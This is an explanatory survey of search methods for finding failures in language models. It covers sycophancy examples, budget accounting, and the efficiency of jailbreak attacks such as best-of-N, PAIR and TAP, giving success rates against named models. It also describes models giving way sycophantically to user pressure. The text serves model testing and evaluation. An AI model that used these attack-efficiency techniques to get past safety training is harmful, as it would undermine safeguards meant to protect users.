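# Sample efficiency of search methods for finding AI model failures

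## What it means to search for a model's failures

Failure search tests an AI model by looking for inputs that make it go wrong. Developers do it before they release a model. Outside auditors and researchers do it afterwards, often with only the access a paying customer has, which lets them send inputs and read the outputs. Language models accept practically any text, so testers can't try every input, and each attempt takes time and money. They therefore want methods with high sample efficiency, which find many failures in a given number of attempts.

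*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of attackers trained by reinforcement learning, includes a harmless example of a model failure. In a conversation about who won the men's singles at the 2021 Australian Open, Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model, correctly named Novak Djokovic. A simulated user objected that other sources disagreed, and the model kept to its answer. The user objected again, more angrily, and claimed that Alexander Zverev had won. The model then said it had made a mistake, named Zverev as champion and gave the score of a final that never took place. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model drops a correct answer or endorses a user's opinion under pressure from the user.

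Here Qwen3-8B is the *target model*, the model under test, and the tester can see only its inputs and outputs. A *query* is one input to the target and the response to it. Each turn of a conversation is one query, so the two objections count as two queries. The *judge* is the classifier, program or language model that labels each response as failing or not, and a *failure* is a single input whose response the judge labels as failing. The *query budget* is the maximum number of target queries a search may use, including any it uses for training.

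Even in this simple case, a judge that looks only for an apology would also flag a model that rightly corrected an earlier error. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), sycophancy and self-correction look like one tendency to change the answer when a model has no room to finish its reasoning, but can be told apart when it does. The judge therefore has to know that the first answer was right. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a test built on engineering statics problems, addresses this by using problems that a model had already solved. When a student insisted that correct work was wrong, the proprietary models rejected the work on 12.4% of those problems, ranging from 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon to 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

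Failures that look alike can have different causes. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, pushed eight models to accept wrong answers, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. On hard logic puzzles that a model could reliably solve, it gave way in 3.5% of conversations, which they call a flip. On puzzles it could not solve, it gave way in 35.5%, which they call deference. The transcripts look the same in both cases, but only in a flip does the model abandon an answer it could have reached. Flips and deference are two *failure modes*, which are groups of failures that share a cause or pattern. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, add that a mode should reflect how the model fails and not merely what the input is about, so "questions on tennis" would not qualify. A search can find many more failures than modes. *ProbeAgent* (2026),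 which tests AI agents on generated tasks, collected 1,244 explained failures and derived 536 failure-mode descriptions from them.

Yang and colleagues' results also show why a list of old failures is a poor guide to a new model, and why testers have to look for each model's weaknesses afresh. The eight models they tested conceded easily checked facts, such as a tennis result, in only 1.3% of conversations, but conceded the hard puzzles in 29.7%. When they ran two of the models again at maximum reasoning, neither conceded a single puzzle or equation, but both still sycophantically endorsed many of the personal choices that users pressed on them.

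### A formal statement of the task

Let *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on be the inputs that a tester sends, and let *s*ᵢ be the judge's score for the target's response to *x*ᵢ. After *t* queries, the tester has a history *H*ₜ of inputs, responses and scores. A search method is a rule for choosing the next input, *x*ₜ₊₁, given *H*ₜ. The goal is to find failures that cover as many distinct failure modes as possible within *B* queries.

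A search differs from an ordinary benchmark because each question it asks can depend on the results of earlier ones. A fixed list of *B* questions also stays within the budget, but its hundredth question is the same regardless of the results of the first ninety-nine.

"As many distinct failure modes as possible" still leaves open how much a repeated failure is worth. A second example of a known mode is useful evidence that the mode is real; a fortieth adds very little. Huang, Jiang and colleagues propose a score that captures this:

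*U* = Σₖ min(*n*ₖ, *m*)

Here *n*ₖ is the number of failures found in mode *k*, and *m* is the maximum number that count from each mode. If *m* = 3, a search that finds forty failures of a single mode scores 3, while a search that finds eight failures spread evenly over four modes scores 8. To use the formula, somebody has to sort the failures into modes, which is difficult.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, avoid the sorting. They maximize the total number of failures found within the budget, on condition that the failing inputs do not overlap too much in their wording, which a program can check quickly. This condition limits near-copies but not repeated causes. Two objections to the tennis answer might share almost no words and still exploit the same weakness.

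### What the tester can see

Engineers who validate aircraft and self-driving cars developed much of the terminology for describing testers' access to a system before language models became common. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call a system a white box if testers can describe its workings formally, and a black box if they do not know its workings or cannot reason about them explicitly. Gray boxes lie in between. White-box methods can sometimes prove that no failure exists. Black-box methods can only sample inputs and outputs, so a long search that finds nothing raises confidence in the system but does not prove that it has no failures. Formal verification works for small neural networks but not for networks with millions or billions of parameters, so a developer with full access to the weights may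 still have to test the model as a black box.

With black-box access to a language model, a tester sees the text of its responses and sometimes also token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word or piece of a word. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) catalogs how earlier studies of sycophancy measured a change of answer. Some used the model's answer probabilities, while others recorded only the letter the model wrote.

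The higher grade matters because it can reveal a near miss. Suppose the first objection had lowered the probability of "Djokovic" from 99% to 70%. The written answer would have stayed the same, so a tester who saw only the text would have recorded a non-failure. The probabilities would have shown that the objection was worth developing. Corso and colleagues recommend graded scores for the same reason. When collisions are rare, the distance by which two aircraft miss each other is much more useful to a search than the fact that they missed.

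Testers who can't see the target's probabilities can recover part of this information from the judge. Lee and colleagues use a classifier that scores each response between −1 and 1, and they count any score above zero as a failure. The score lets their method distinguish a mildly bad response from a harmless one. But it applies only to the response the target gave, so it doesn't show whether the target was close to giving a different one.

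### Why queries are scarce

Price is the most visible limit. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement prices the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. A short query to Claude Fable 5.2, with 500 tokens in and 300 out, costs 1.6 cents, so ten thousand cost $160. Long reasoning costs much more. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, some replies at maximum reasoning exceeded a limit of 64,000 tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, a reply of that length costs about $2.56, so ten thousand would cost more than $25,000.

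Tests of agents also use tokens quickly, because agents take many steps and call tools before they finish. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) tested airline, retail and telecom agents with simulated users, and total token use ranged from about 200,000 to more than 2 million across configurations. It plots failures against tokens rather than conversations, which makes sense when one conversation can be many times longer than another. Providers also limit how fast a search can run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page describes caps on requests and tokens, which can stretch a large search over days even if the tester has enough money.

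Human attention is probably the tightest limit. Yang and colleagues collected 103,939 graded replies, and two language-model judges labeled nearly all of them. Three human annotators labeled a sample of 200, or about 0.2%. Human readers were also least reliable on the replies that most needed them. On 120 replies where the two judges agreed, the human majority agreed with them 118 times. On 60 replies where the judges disagreed about whether the model had given way, the human majority sided with one judge 29 times and the other 27 times, and the annotators disagreed more among themselves.

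### The loop that search methods share

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps: propose, score, select and update. The loop applies equally well to harmless failures. In the tennis case, the *proposer*, the part of the method that produces the next inputs to try, writes several objections. The tester sends them to the target, and the judge scores the responses. The method then selects which objections to build on, perhaps choosing one that names a false winner over one that only expresses doubt. Finally, it updates whatever it uses to store the results, and the next round of proposals starts from there.

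Search methods differ most in that memory. The simplest place to keep it is a language model's context, the text the model reads before it writes. The proposer reads earlier attempts with their results and writes a new one. *PROBELLM* works broadly this way, using a search tree to pick which earlier test the language model should build on.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of inputs instead. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the method scores every candidate, keeps the best, alters them to make new variants and repeats.

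In Bayesian optimization, the memory is a *surrogate*, a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts the judge's score for untested inputs. The method next queries the inputs that look most promising, given both the predicted score and its uncertainty.

Reinforcement learning stores the results in the weights of a second language model, the *policy*. Training adjusts those weights until the policy writes inputs that make the target fail. A policy trained this way wrote both objections in the tennis conversation.

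### Finding one failure, finding many kinds, and estimating how often

Testers use the word "search" for three jobs, and a method that is efficient at one may be poor at another.

If a developer believes that a new model no longer gives way on simple facts, a single counterexample is enough to prove them wrong. Corso and colleagues use the term "falsification" for finding any input for which a system violates its specification. A stricter version is to find the most likely such input, because a failure that could occur under ordinary conditions matters more than a very unlikely one. The natural measure of efficiency is the number of queries before the first success, which favors methods that pick a promising lead and follow it as far as possible.

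That habit becomes a handicap when the goal is to find many kinds of failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods tend to converge on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. A search that had found the angry objection about Zverev could use its remaining queries on variations of it and report a very high success rate. To find another kind of failure, it must give up some near-certain successes and try inputs that may well yield nothing. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) aims for both effectiveness and diversity, in a space so large that the search can try only a small part of it.

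The remaining job is to estimate how often a model fails in use, which is an average over the inputs that real users send. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". Suppose, as an invented example, that one in a thousand real objections is angry and names a false winner, and that the target model gives way to 60% of these and to no others. If a search makes half of its objections this kind, it will record failures on 30% of its queries, while real users would see the failure in 0.06% of their objections.

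Importance sampling is the standard correction. The tester oversamples the inputs or responses that are likely to be failures, then weights each one by its frequency in reality divided by its frequency in the test. In the invented case, each angry objection gets a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.002, which reduces the 30% to 0.06%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies the method to the many possible responses to one fixed prompt and describes its main weakness, under-coverage. If the test hardly ever produces a type of failure that does occur in reality, the few examples it does produce get enormous weights, and the estimate can vary wildly or collapse.

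Estimating failure rates is worth the trouble because models handle far more queries in use than in testing, so a failure too rare to appear in thousands of test queries can still occur many times among a billion users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict such failures by extrapolating from smaller tests. It used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

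## Counting the budget and setting the random-sampling baseline

Queries to the target model are only part of what a search uses. The proposer and the judge are often language models that cost money for every token. Training a policy and trying out settings also take queries before the search begins. Counting only the queries made during the search leaves all of this out and can make a method look more efficient than it is.

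### What a search can spend

| Cost | What to count |
|---|---|
| Target queries | Every input to the target, including retries and inputs that the target refuses |
| Conversation turns | One query per turn, plus the tokens the target processes again from earlier turns |
| Judge calls | Every response the judge scores while the search is running |
| Proposer tokens | Everything the proposer reads and writes, including the history it rereads each round |
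| Training queries | Target queries that train a policy or fit a surrogate |
| Offline data | Transcripts or known failures that the method needs before it starts |
| Tuning runs | Trial searches to choose settings, including unsuccessful ones |
| Computation | Arithmetic operations or processor hours for models that testers run themselves |
| Time | Hours from start to finish, which depend on how many queries can run at once |

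Some of these resources are used in every search, and others only once. If training a policy takes 100,000 queries and the policy is then used in 50 searches, training adds 2,000 queries to the count for each search. This is called *amortization*, and it only helps if the later searches happen.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose two methods find the same ten failure modes in the same target. Method A uses a simple program to make random changes to a stock of inputs. Method B has a language model read the results so far and write each new input. A target query costs 1.6 cents, the price of a short query to Claude Fable 5.2, and a judge call costs 0.4 cents. Method B's language model is billed at the same token prices. It reads 30,000 tokens and writes 2,000 for each new input, which costs 32 cents.

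| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Target queries | 4,000 | 500 |
| Target cost | $64 | $8 |
| Judge cost | $16 | $2 |
| Proposer cost | about $0 | $160 |
| Total | $80 | $170 |

Method B needs an eighth as many queries as method A but costs more than twice as much. It is also slower, because it has to wait for each result before it writes the next input, while method A can send hundreds of queries at once. At 40 seconds a round, method B's 500 rounds take over five hours.

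The ranking reverses again if the target is expensive. If long reasoning brings the price of each reply to $2.56, method A costs about $10,256 and method B about $1,442. At these proposer and judge prices, method B is cheaper when a target query costs more than about 4.2 cents.

The same reversal occurs in real data. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026) built L2C, a system in which a trained controller reorganizes a team of language-model agents as they search for inputs that break a target's safeguards. They compared it with six other methods and counted the tokens used by the controller, the agents, the target and the judge. In their main setup, PAIR, a simple method in which one language model keeps rewriting an input in response to feedback, made the most target queries (18.4 per case) but used the fewest tokens (2.45 million). L2C made the fewest queries (7.6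 per case) but used 3.35 million tokens. The target accounted for only 2.5% to 7.3% of each method's tokens, so counting only target queries would have left out nearly all the tokens used.

PAIR uses few tokens partly because it achieves less, succeeding in 68.5% of cases against 84.5% for L2C. Xing and colleagues therefore also compared how many tokens each method needed to reach the same success rate. L2C needed 2.40 million tokens per case to reach 75%, the most efficient alternative needed 3.30 million, and PAIR never reached 75%. These figures exclude the training of L2C's controller, which they account for separately. Token totals also don't measure monetary cost, because a token from a large model can cost many times as much as one from a small model.

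### What independent sampling costs

The simplest search draws inputs at random and learns nothing from the results. Its cost is easy to calculate, which makes it a useful yardstick. Suppose each query has the same probability *p* of producing a failure, independently of the others. One query finds nothing with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* queries in a row all find nothing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. So the chance of at least one failure is

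P(at least one failure in *n* queries) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

*E* is the average number of queries needed to find the first failure. The tester always makes one query. With probability 1 − *p* it finds nothing, so the tester is back at the start and needs another *E* queries on average. Hence *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

If the target fails on 0.1% of queries, random sampling takes 1,000 queries on average to find the first failure, but a tester who budgets exactly 1,000 has only a 63% chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* queries, (0.999)ⁿ, has to fall to 0.05, which takes about 2,995 queries. In general, a 95% chance of finding a failure takes about 3/*p* queries, where *p* is the failure rate. If 3,000 random queries turn up no failures, the tester can rule out failure rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but not lower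 ones.

The formula holds for a varied pool of inputs as long as every query is a fresh random draw from the pool. It gives the wrong answer when a tester queries each topic on a fixed list *n* times and counts the topics that produced at least one failure. Suppose half the topics fail on 1% of queries and half on 0.01%, for an average of 0.505%. With 1,000 queries per topic, the formula applied to that average predicts failures on 99.4% of topics. The true figure is about 55%, because the topics with the 1% rate all fail early and most of the others produce no failures.

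*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) documents this effect for math problems and harmful requests. Each problem follows the exponential formula, but the average over problems improves much more slowly, roughly as a power law, because a few problems are extremely hard.

### Repeating an input or trying a new one

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so an input that passes once may fail the next time. A tester can therefore use a query either to repeat an old input or to try a new one.

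Sending the same prompt many times can reveal failures that a single response misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to five small open models, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random samples, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

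Rewording a request can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, again without any trickery, and the estimated probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability went from about one in a million to 19%.

A small example shows why new inputs usually make better use of a query. Suppose that one wording in ten makes the target fail 20% of the time and the other nine never do. The tester can't tell them apart in advance and has 50 queries:

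- One wording, repeated 50 times, finds a failure with probability 10%, since the tester has to pick the right wording at the outset.
- Ten wordings, repeated five times each, find one with probability 50%.
- Fifty wordings, tried once each, find one with probability 64%.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, gives the general formula. With *N* variants of a request and *M* repeats of each, the chance of at least one failure is

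1 − [average over variants of (1 − *p*)ᴹ]ᴺ

where *p* now differs from variant to variant. The average of (1 − *p*)ᴹ is never smaller than the average of (1 − *p*) raised to the power *M*, so repeats can at best match the same number of fresh variants.

Repeats can still be worthwhile if a new variant uses more of the budget than a repeat. In Biroli's model, the first few repeats are nearly as useful as new variants, but later ones are less useful. The fitted turning point is roughly two repeats for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 15 for Gemma-2-9B. Most of these experiments varied the input by adding noise to the language model's internal representation of the text. Testers with only query access can't do this, so the numbers are only a rough guide for them.

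*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) compared repeating harmful requests unchanged with randomly varying their spelling and capitalization, using commercial models. With 500 attempts per request, the varied versions succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as plain repetition did. However, the successful text inputs worked only about 30% of the time when sent again. Before reporting a failure, a tester should therefore use some queries to repeat it and find out whether it happens regularly or occurred by chance.

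### Better inputs or more samples

Many search methods put their effort into improving one input step by step. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, asked whether that effort would be better spent on drawing more responses. They treat an attack as a way of dividing a fixed budget *B*. Step *t* of the optimization, which rewrites the input to make a harmful response more likely, costs *C*ₜ. The attacker then draws *n*ₜ responses to the current input, at a cost of about *c* each. The total has to stay within the budget:

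Σₜ (*C*ₜ + *n*ₜ*c*) ≤ *B*

Most attacks of this kind run all their optimization steps and then draw a single response. Best-of-N does no optimization and draws one response to each random variant.

Beyer and colleagues ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They saved the input after every attack step and sampled many responses to each, so they could later compare ways of dividing the budget between steps and responses. They measured the budget in arithmetic operations, and one step of PAIR used 35 times as many as sampling one more response of 256 tokens. The ratio was 92 for GCG, which uses the target's internal gradients to choose which tokens to replace, so 250 steps of GCG used as many operations as 23,000 extra responses. For the most compute-intensive attack, the ratio was 392.

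The usual division of the budget was far from the best one. Stopping optimization much earlier and drawing 100 to 200 responses matched the harm of the original attacks with the least computation, reducing it by up to a factor of 100. At equal computation, extra sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. Drawing the extra responses at the end or spreading them over the optimization steps made little difference.

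Sampling more responses also changed which model looked safer. After 250 steps of GCG, with one response per request, Gemma 3 1B gave harmful answers to 20% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B to 37%. With 50 responses per request, Gemma gave at least one harmful answer to 87% of requests and Llama to 79%. Comparing models on one attempt per input can therefore make the wrong model look safer if users or attackers will try many times.

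Beyer and colleagues then checked whether optimization was improving the inputs. They sampled 50 responses to the input from each step and compared the results with those for the first step's input. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, produced consistently better inputs. An attack that samples a response at every step will show a rising success rate even if its inputs never improve, because each step gives it another chance to succeed.

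Optimization is still useful because some failures are so unlikely under the original wording that no realistic number of repeats will find them. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling 50 responses per plain request succeeded on 46% of requests, and sampling 1,000 succeeded on only 65%. Inputs from 250 optimization steps with a different objective reached 84% with 50 responses.

The cost ratios come from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, running on the researchers' own hardware. The ratios are different for a tester who pays for each query. In the hypothetical ledger, each response costs two cents, including the judge, so method B's 32-cent proposal costs as much as 16 more responses. That 16-to-1 ratio is lower than PAIR's but still large enough to determine which method is cheaper.

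### How best-of-N improves with more attempts

Best-of-N is known as an attack largely because of Hughes and colleagues, who gave each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered attempt succeeded on 0.6% of the requests, 100 altered attempts on 41%, and 10,000 on 78%. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request cost $9 in total and succeeded on half the requests. These models are now more than two years old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones, but researchers are still interested in how success grows with the number of attempts.

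Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate *S* at *N* attempts roughly followed a power law, −log *S* = *aN*⁻ᵇ. They fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the results of runs about ten times as long, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended up with high success rates.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a similar curve from the spread in difficulty between requests. They assume that the success probabilities of the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If a tester has measured the success rate *S*ₙ at *n* attempts, the forecast for a larger number *N* is

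*S*ₙ → *S*_N = 1 − (1 − *S*ₙ)(*n*/*N*)^α

The exponent α is small when many requests are very hard to break. If 100 attempts break 60% of requests and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. Estimating α requires only the number of successes and failures on each request, so query access is enough. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

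They also found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes succeeded less often than a more sophisticated attack on the first attempt, but more often by the fifteenth. Even a fair comparison at one budget may therefore not hold at another.

Biroli disputes that any fixed power law exists. In tests on two Qwen models, the exponent kept rising with the number of attempts, from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred. Improvement became faster and exponential at the end of the curve, but this was consistent with the limited size of the test set, because once only the hardest of the 400 requests remains, the curve depends only on the odds for that request. Biroli's alternative predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2, while the beta-distribution forecast was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

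That is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but forecasting this way takes many queries. Biroli fitted the model to 30,000 responses per request (100 variants, each repeated 300 times), three times the 10,000 that the forecast covered. For a tester who wants to save queries, Feng and colleagues' method is better, provided the forecast doesn't reach too far ahead.

All these curves count what the judge flags. In Biroli's human audit, only 14% of the responses that the main judge flagged on one model were actually harmful. Best-of-N is especially vulnerable to this problem because each additional attempt adds another chance of a false positive.

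### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Best-of-N forecasts cover a fixed list of requests, but a developer may want to know how bad the worst input will be among the many that users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* estimates this using the elicitation probability, the chance that a given input produces the unwanted behavior. It used 900 queries to predict risks at 90,000.

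The method estimates this probability for every test input and keeps the ten highest. It converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plots the scores against the logarithm of how rare such an input is. If the points fall on a straight line, extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set of inputs. A forecast from ten points depends heavily on which inputs were in the test, and it assumes that users will send the same kinds of input as the testers did.

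*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* also uses its forecasts to decide whether a tester should have a cheap model write many inputs or a better model, 10 to 100 times as expensive, write fewer. After small trials of both, the forecast picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings, while always picking the option that was better more often would have been right in 54%. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100 in the probability they reached, the forecast was right 79% of the time. Small trials can therefore prevent large budgeting mistakes, but they help little in close cases.

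The main obstacle is measuring the probabilities. Most of the experiments read them directly from the target's token probabilities, but a tester who sees only text needs a hundred or more responses per input. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling. They sample from a copy of the target whose internal activations they alter to steer it toward the unwanted behavior. Their estimates match those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses are enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method works for sycophancy as well as harmful requests and helps most where the behavior is rarest, but it requires the target's weights.

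*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for testers who don't have a model's weights. The method moves in stages toward increasingly severe behavior and tracks how rare each stage is. Eshra and colleagues used it, with as few as 200 evaluations, to estimate how often ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 consume excessive resources. The probabilities refer to an artificial distribution of inputs that the method builds with a second language model, so they are suitable for comparing models but not for predicting how often real users will see the behavior.

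### The baseline a search has to beat

Since random sampling finds failures without any learning, a search method earns its complexity only if it beats best-of-N at equal cost. Suppose a random attempt costs *c*ᵣ and fails with probability *p*ᵣ, while an attempt by the search method costs *c*ₛ and fails with probability *p*ₛ, after a one-off cost *F* for training and tuning. When the goal is a single failure, the search method is cheaper on average if

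*F* + *c*ₛ/*p*ₛ < *c*ᵣ/*p*ᵣ

Without a one-off cost, a method whose attempts cost 17 times as much must make the target fail more than 17 times as often to be cheaper per failure. In the ledger, method B costs 34 cents per attempt and method A costs two cents, which is that same ratio. Method B needs only an eighth as many attempts, so its failures are more expensive to find. With the expensive target, the ratio of costs per attempt falls to about 1.1, and method B becomes much cheaper per failure than method A.

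Published search methods don't always beat random sampling on an equal budget. In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) gave several methods the same amount of computation. Best-of-N scored 51% on their measure of how strongly the target showed a behavior, while two methods that search over inputs scored 32% and 34%. Researchers in molecular design had the same problem and re-tested their methods under one fixed budget.

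The baseline also has to be strong. Each attempt should use a new input, because repeating a single input can waste most of the budget. If the search method uses a language model as its proposer, the baseline should use the same model with the same instructions but without the results of earlier attempts, so that any difference comes from learning from those results. When the goal is to find many failure modes, the baseline should keep every failure it finds, not only the highest-scoring one. The better method can change with the budget, so the comparison should cover several budgets, including the one the tester expects to have.

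## Search by a language model that learns from earlier attempts

Best-of-N doesn't use the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones. The simplest way to do so is to show a language model the earlier attempts, the target's responses and the judge's scores, and ask it for a better attempt. This requires no training, so a tester can start with query access to the target, a judge and a written description of the failure.

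### A single chain of revisions

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, set out the basic method, PAIR, as a chain of revisions. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer reads its instructions and the history so far. It writes a new input, with a short note on how the input improves on earlier ones.
2. The tester sends the input to the target, which sees none of the earlier attempts.
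3. The judge scores the response.
4. If the response counts as a failure, the search stops. Otherwise the program adds the input, response and score to the history, and the next round begins.

An invented run on the tennis question shows how the history helps. Each attempt is a single message that asks who won the men's singles at the 2021 Australian Open and pressures the target to answer wrongly. The judge gives 1 for a firm correct answer and 10 for a wrong one. The proposer's first message adds only that sources disagree. The target answers Djokovic, which scores 1. The proposer notes that this message offered no alternative, so it names Zverev in the second. The target still answers Djokovic but adds that it may be mistaken, which scores 4. The third message names Zverev again, and in it the user claims to have watched him lift the trophy. The target now answers Zverev, which scores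 10, and the search ends after three queries.

In the second round, the proposer had both the score and the wording of the hedge as feedback. Many other search methods use only the score. In Chao and colleagues' experiments, PAIR's judge gave only a yes or no, so PAIR's proposer had to work out from the response whether an unsuccessful attempt had come close.

Chao and colleagues ran PAIR in 30 parallel chains of at most three rounds each, or up to 90 queries per request. With the open model Mixtral 8x7B as proposer, PAIR succeeded on 88 of 100 harmful requests to Vicuna-13B, and the successful searches took ten queries on average. GCG, the gradient-based method, used about 256,000 queries per request and succeeded on 56%. PAIR did much worse against models with stronger safety training, succeeding on 4% of requests to Llama-2 and none to Claude 2. All these targets are now far out of date,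 but the comparison with GCG shows that having a language model write whole messages can take far fewer queries than searching over individual tokens.

PAIR runs many short chains because long ones used queries inefficiently. Most successes came on the first or second query of a chain, and each further round added less. The first query in a chain has no feedback to learn from, and with 30 chains, first queries use up to a third of the query budget. Much of PAIR's success therefore comes from best-of-N sampling with a well-instructed proposer. The revisions still contribute something, as Beyer and colleagues' comparison of early and late inputs showed.

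### Branching and pruning

In a single chain of revisions, one bad idea can send all the later rounds in the wrong direction. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) replaced the chain with a tree. In its method, TAP, the proposer writes four revisions of each current input. A language model discards any that no longer ask for the same thing, and the target answers the rest. The judge scores the answers from 1 to 10, and the ten highest-scoring inputs go through to the next round. The search stops at the first success or after ten rounds.

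*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), which builds on TAP, describes it as a beam search, meaning a search that carries a fixed number of candidates from round to round. If *S*ₜ is the set of inputs kept after round *t*, and *W* is the number the method keeps, then

*S*ₜ₊₁ = the *W* highest-scoring revisions of inputs in *S*ₜ that pass the off-topic filter

With *W* = 10 and four revisions of each input, a round takes at most 40 queries. PAIR is the special case with one revision per input and no pruning.

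In the tennis example, one of the four revisions of the first message might name Zverev, another might mention a newspaper report, a third might have the user claim to have been in the stadium, and the fourth might ask about the women's final. The filter saves a query by removing the fourth, because a wrong answer about the women's final isn't the failure the tester is looking for. The other three go to the target, and the next round can build on all of them.

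Mehrotra and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing it. The target was GPT-4-Turbo, and the test set had 50 harmful requests.

| Method | Requests that succeeded | Average queries per request |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| TAP without the off-topic filter | 72% | 55.4 |
| TAP without branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR | 44% | 47.1 |

The version without branching makes few queries per run, so it was repeated 40 times, and a request counted as successful if any run succeeded. It still succeeded on far fewer requests, which is good evidence that choosing the best of several revisions before continuing helps. The filter mainly saves queries. It may also raise the success rate, since off-topic inputs can otherwise take some of the ten places from useful ones, but the 12-point difference comes from only six requests.

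These query counts exclude calls to the model that runs the filter, which has to read every revision. TAP sometimes needs more queries than PAIR. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP used 116.2 queries per request and PAIR used 55.0, though TAP succeeded on 60% of requests and PAIR on 24%.

### Tree search over topics

PAIR and TAP both look for one way to produce a failure the tester has already specified. Mapping a model's weaknesses also requires choosing what to ask about. *PROBELLM*, by Huang and colleagues, makes this choice using a tree in which every node is a test question the target has already answered.

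The search starts from benchmark questions that the target got wrong, and it grows the tree in two ways. A *macro* step looks for new topics. The program groups the existing questions by meaning, picks one representative from each group and asks the proposer for a question unlike any of them. A *micro* step varies the details of one question. From the tennis question, a micro step might produce a question about another year or tournament, while a macro step might produce one about chemistry or programming. The proposer can run Python code and search the web, both to write questions and to check the reference answers, and the method only uses questions whose answers it can verify.

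To decide which question to build on, the program computes an upper confidence bound for each candidate, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to the failure rate seen so far:

score(*v*) = *E*(*v*)/*N*(*v*) + β √(ln *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*))

Here *N*(*v*) is the number of tests already built on question *v*, and *E*(*v*) is the number of those tests that the target failed. *N*(*u*) is the number of tests already built on the parent node *u*, and β sets how strongly the search favors questions it has hardly explored.

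Suppose β is 0.5. The target has failed four of ten tests built on a tennis question and passed the only test built on a chemistry question. The tennis question scores 0.4 + 0.24 = 0.64 and the chemistry question scores 0 + 0.77 = 0.77, so the search builds its next test on the chemistry question, even though that question has produced no failures. If the target passes that test too, the chemistry score drops to 0.56 and the search returns to the tennis question. The search uses the same rule to choose between macro and micro steps.

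Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 generated questions for each of five benchmarks, or 500 per model. The models failed between 31% and 90% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark. Writing, checking and judging a question cost less than ten cents on average, so a full run on one model cost less than $50.

More usefully, *PROBELLM* found more varied failures than the existing benchmarks did. A clustering program sorted about 240 of Llama-3.1-8B's benchmark failures into four groups, and about 240 of the failures *PROBELLM* found for that model into 19. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number of groups rose from two to 11. However, between 32% and 51% of *PROBELLM*'s failures didn't fit any group on the five models for which Huang and colleagues report this figure.

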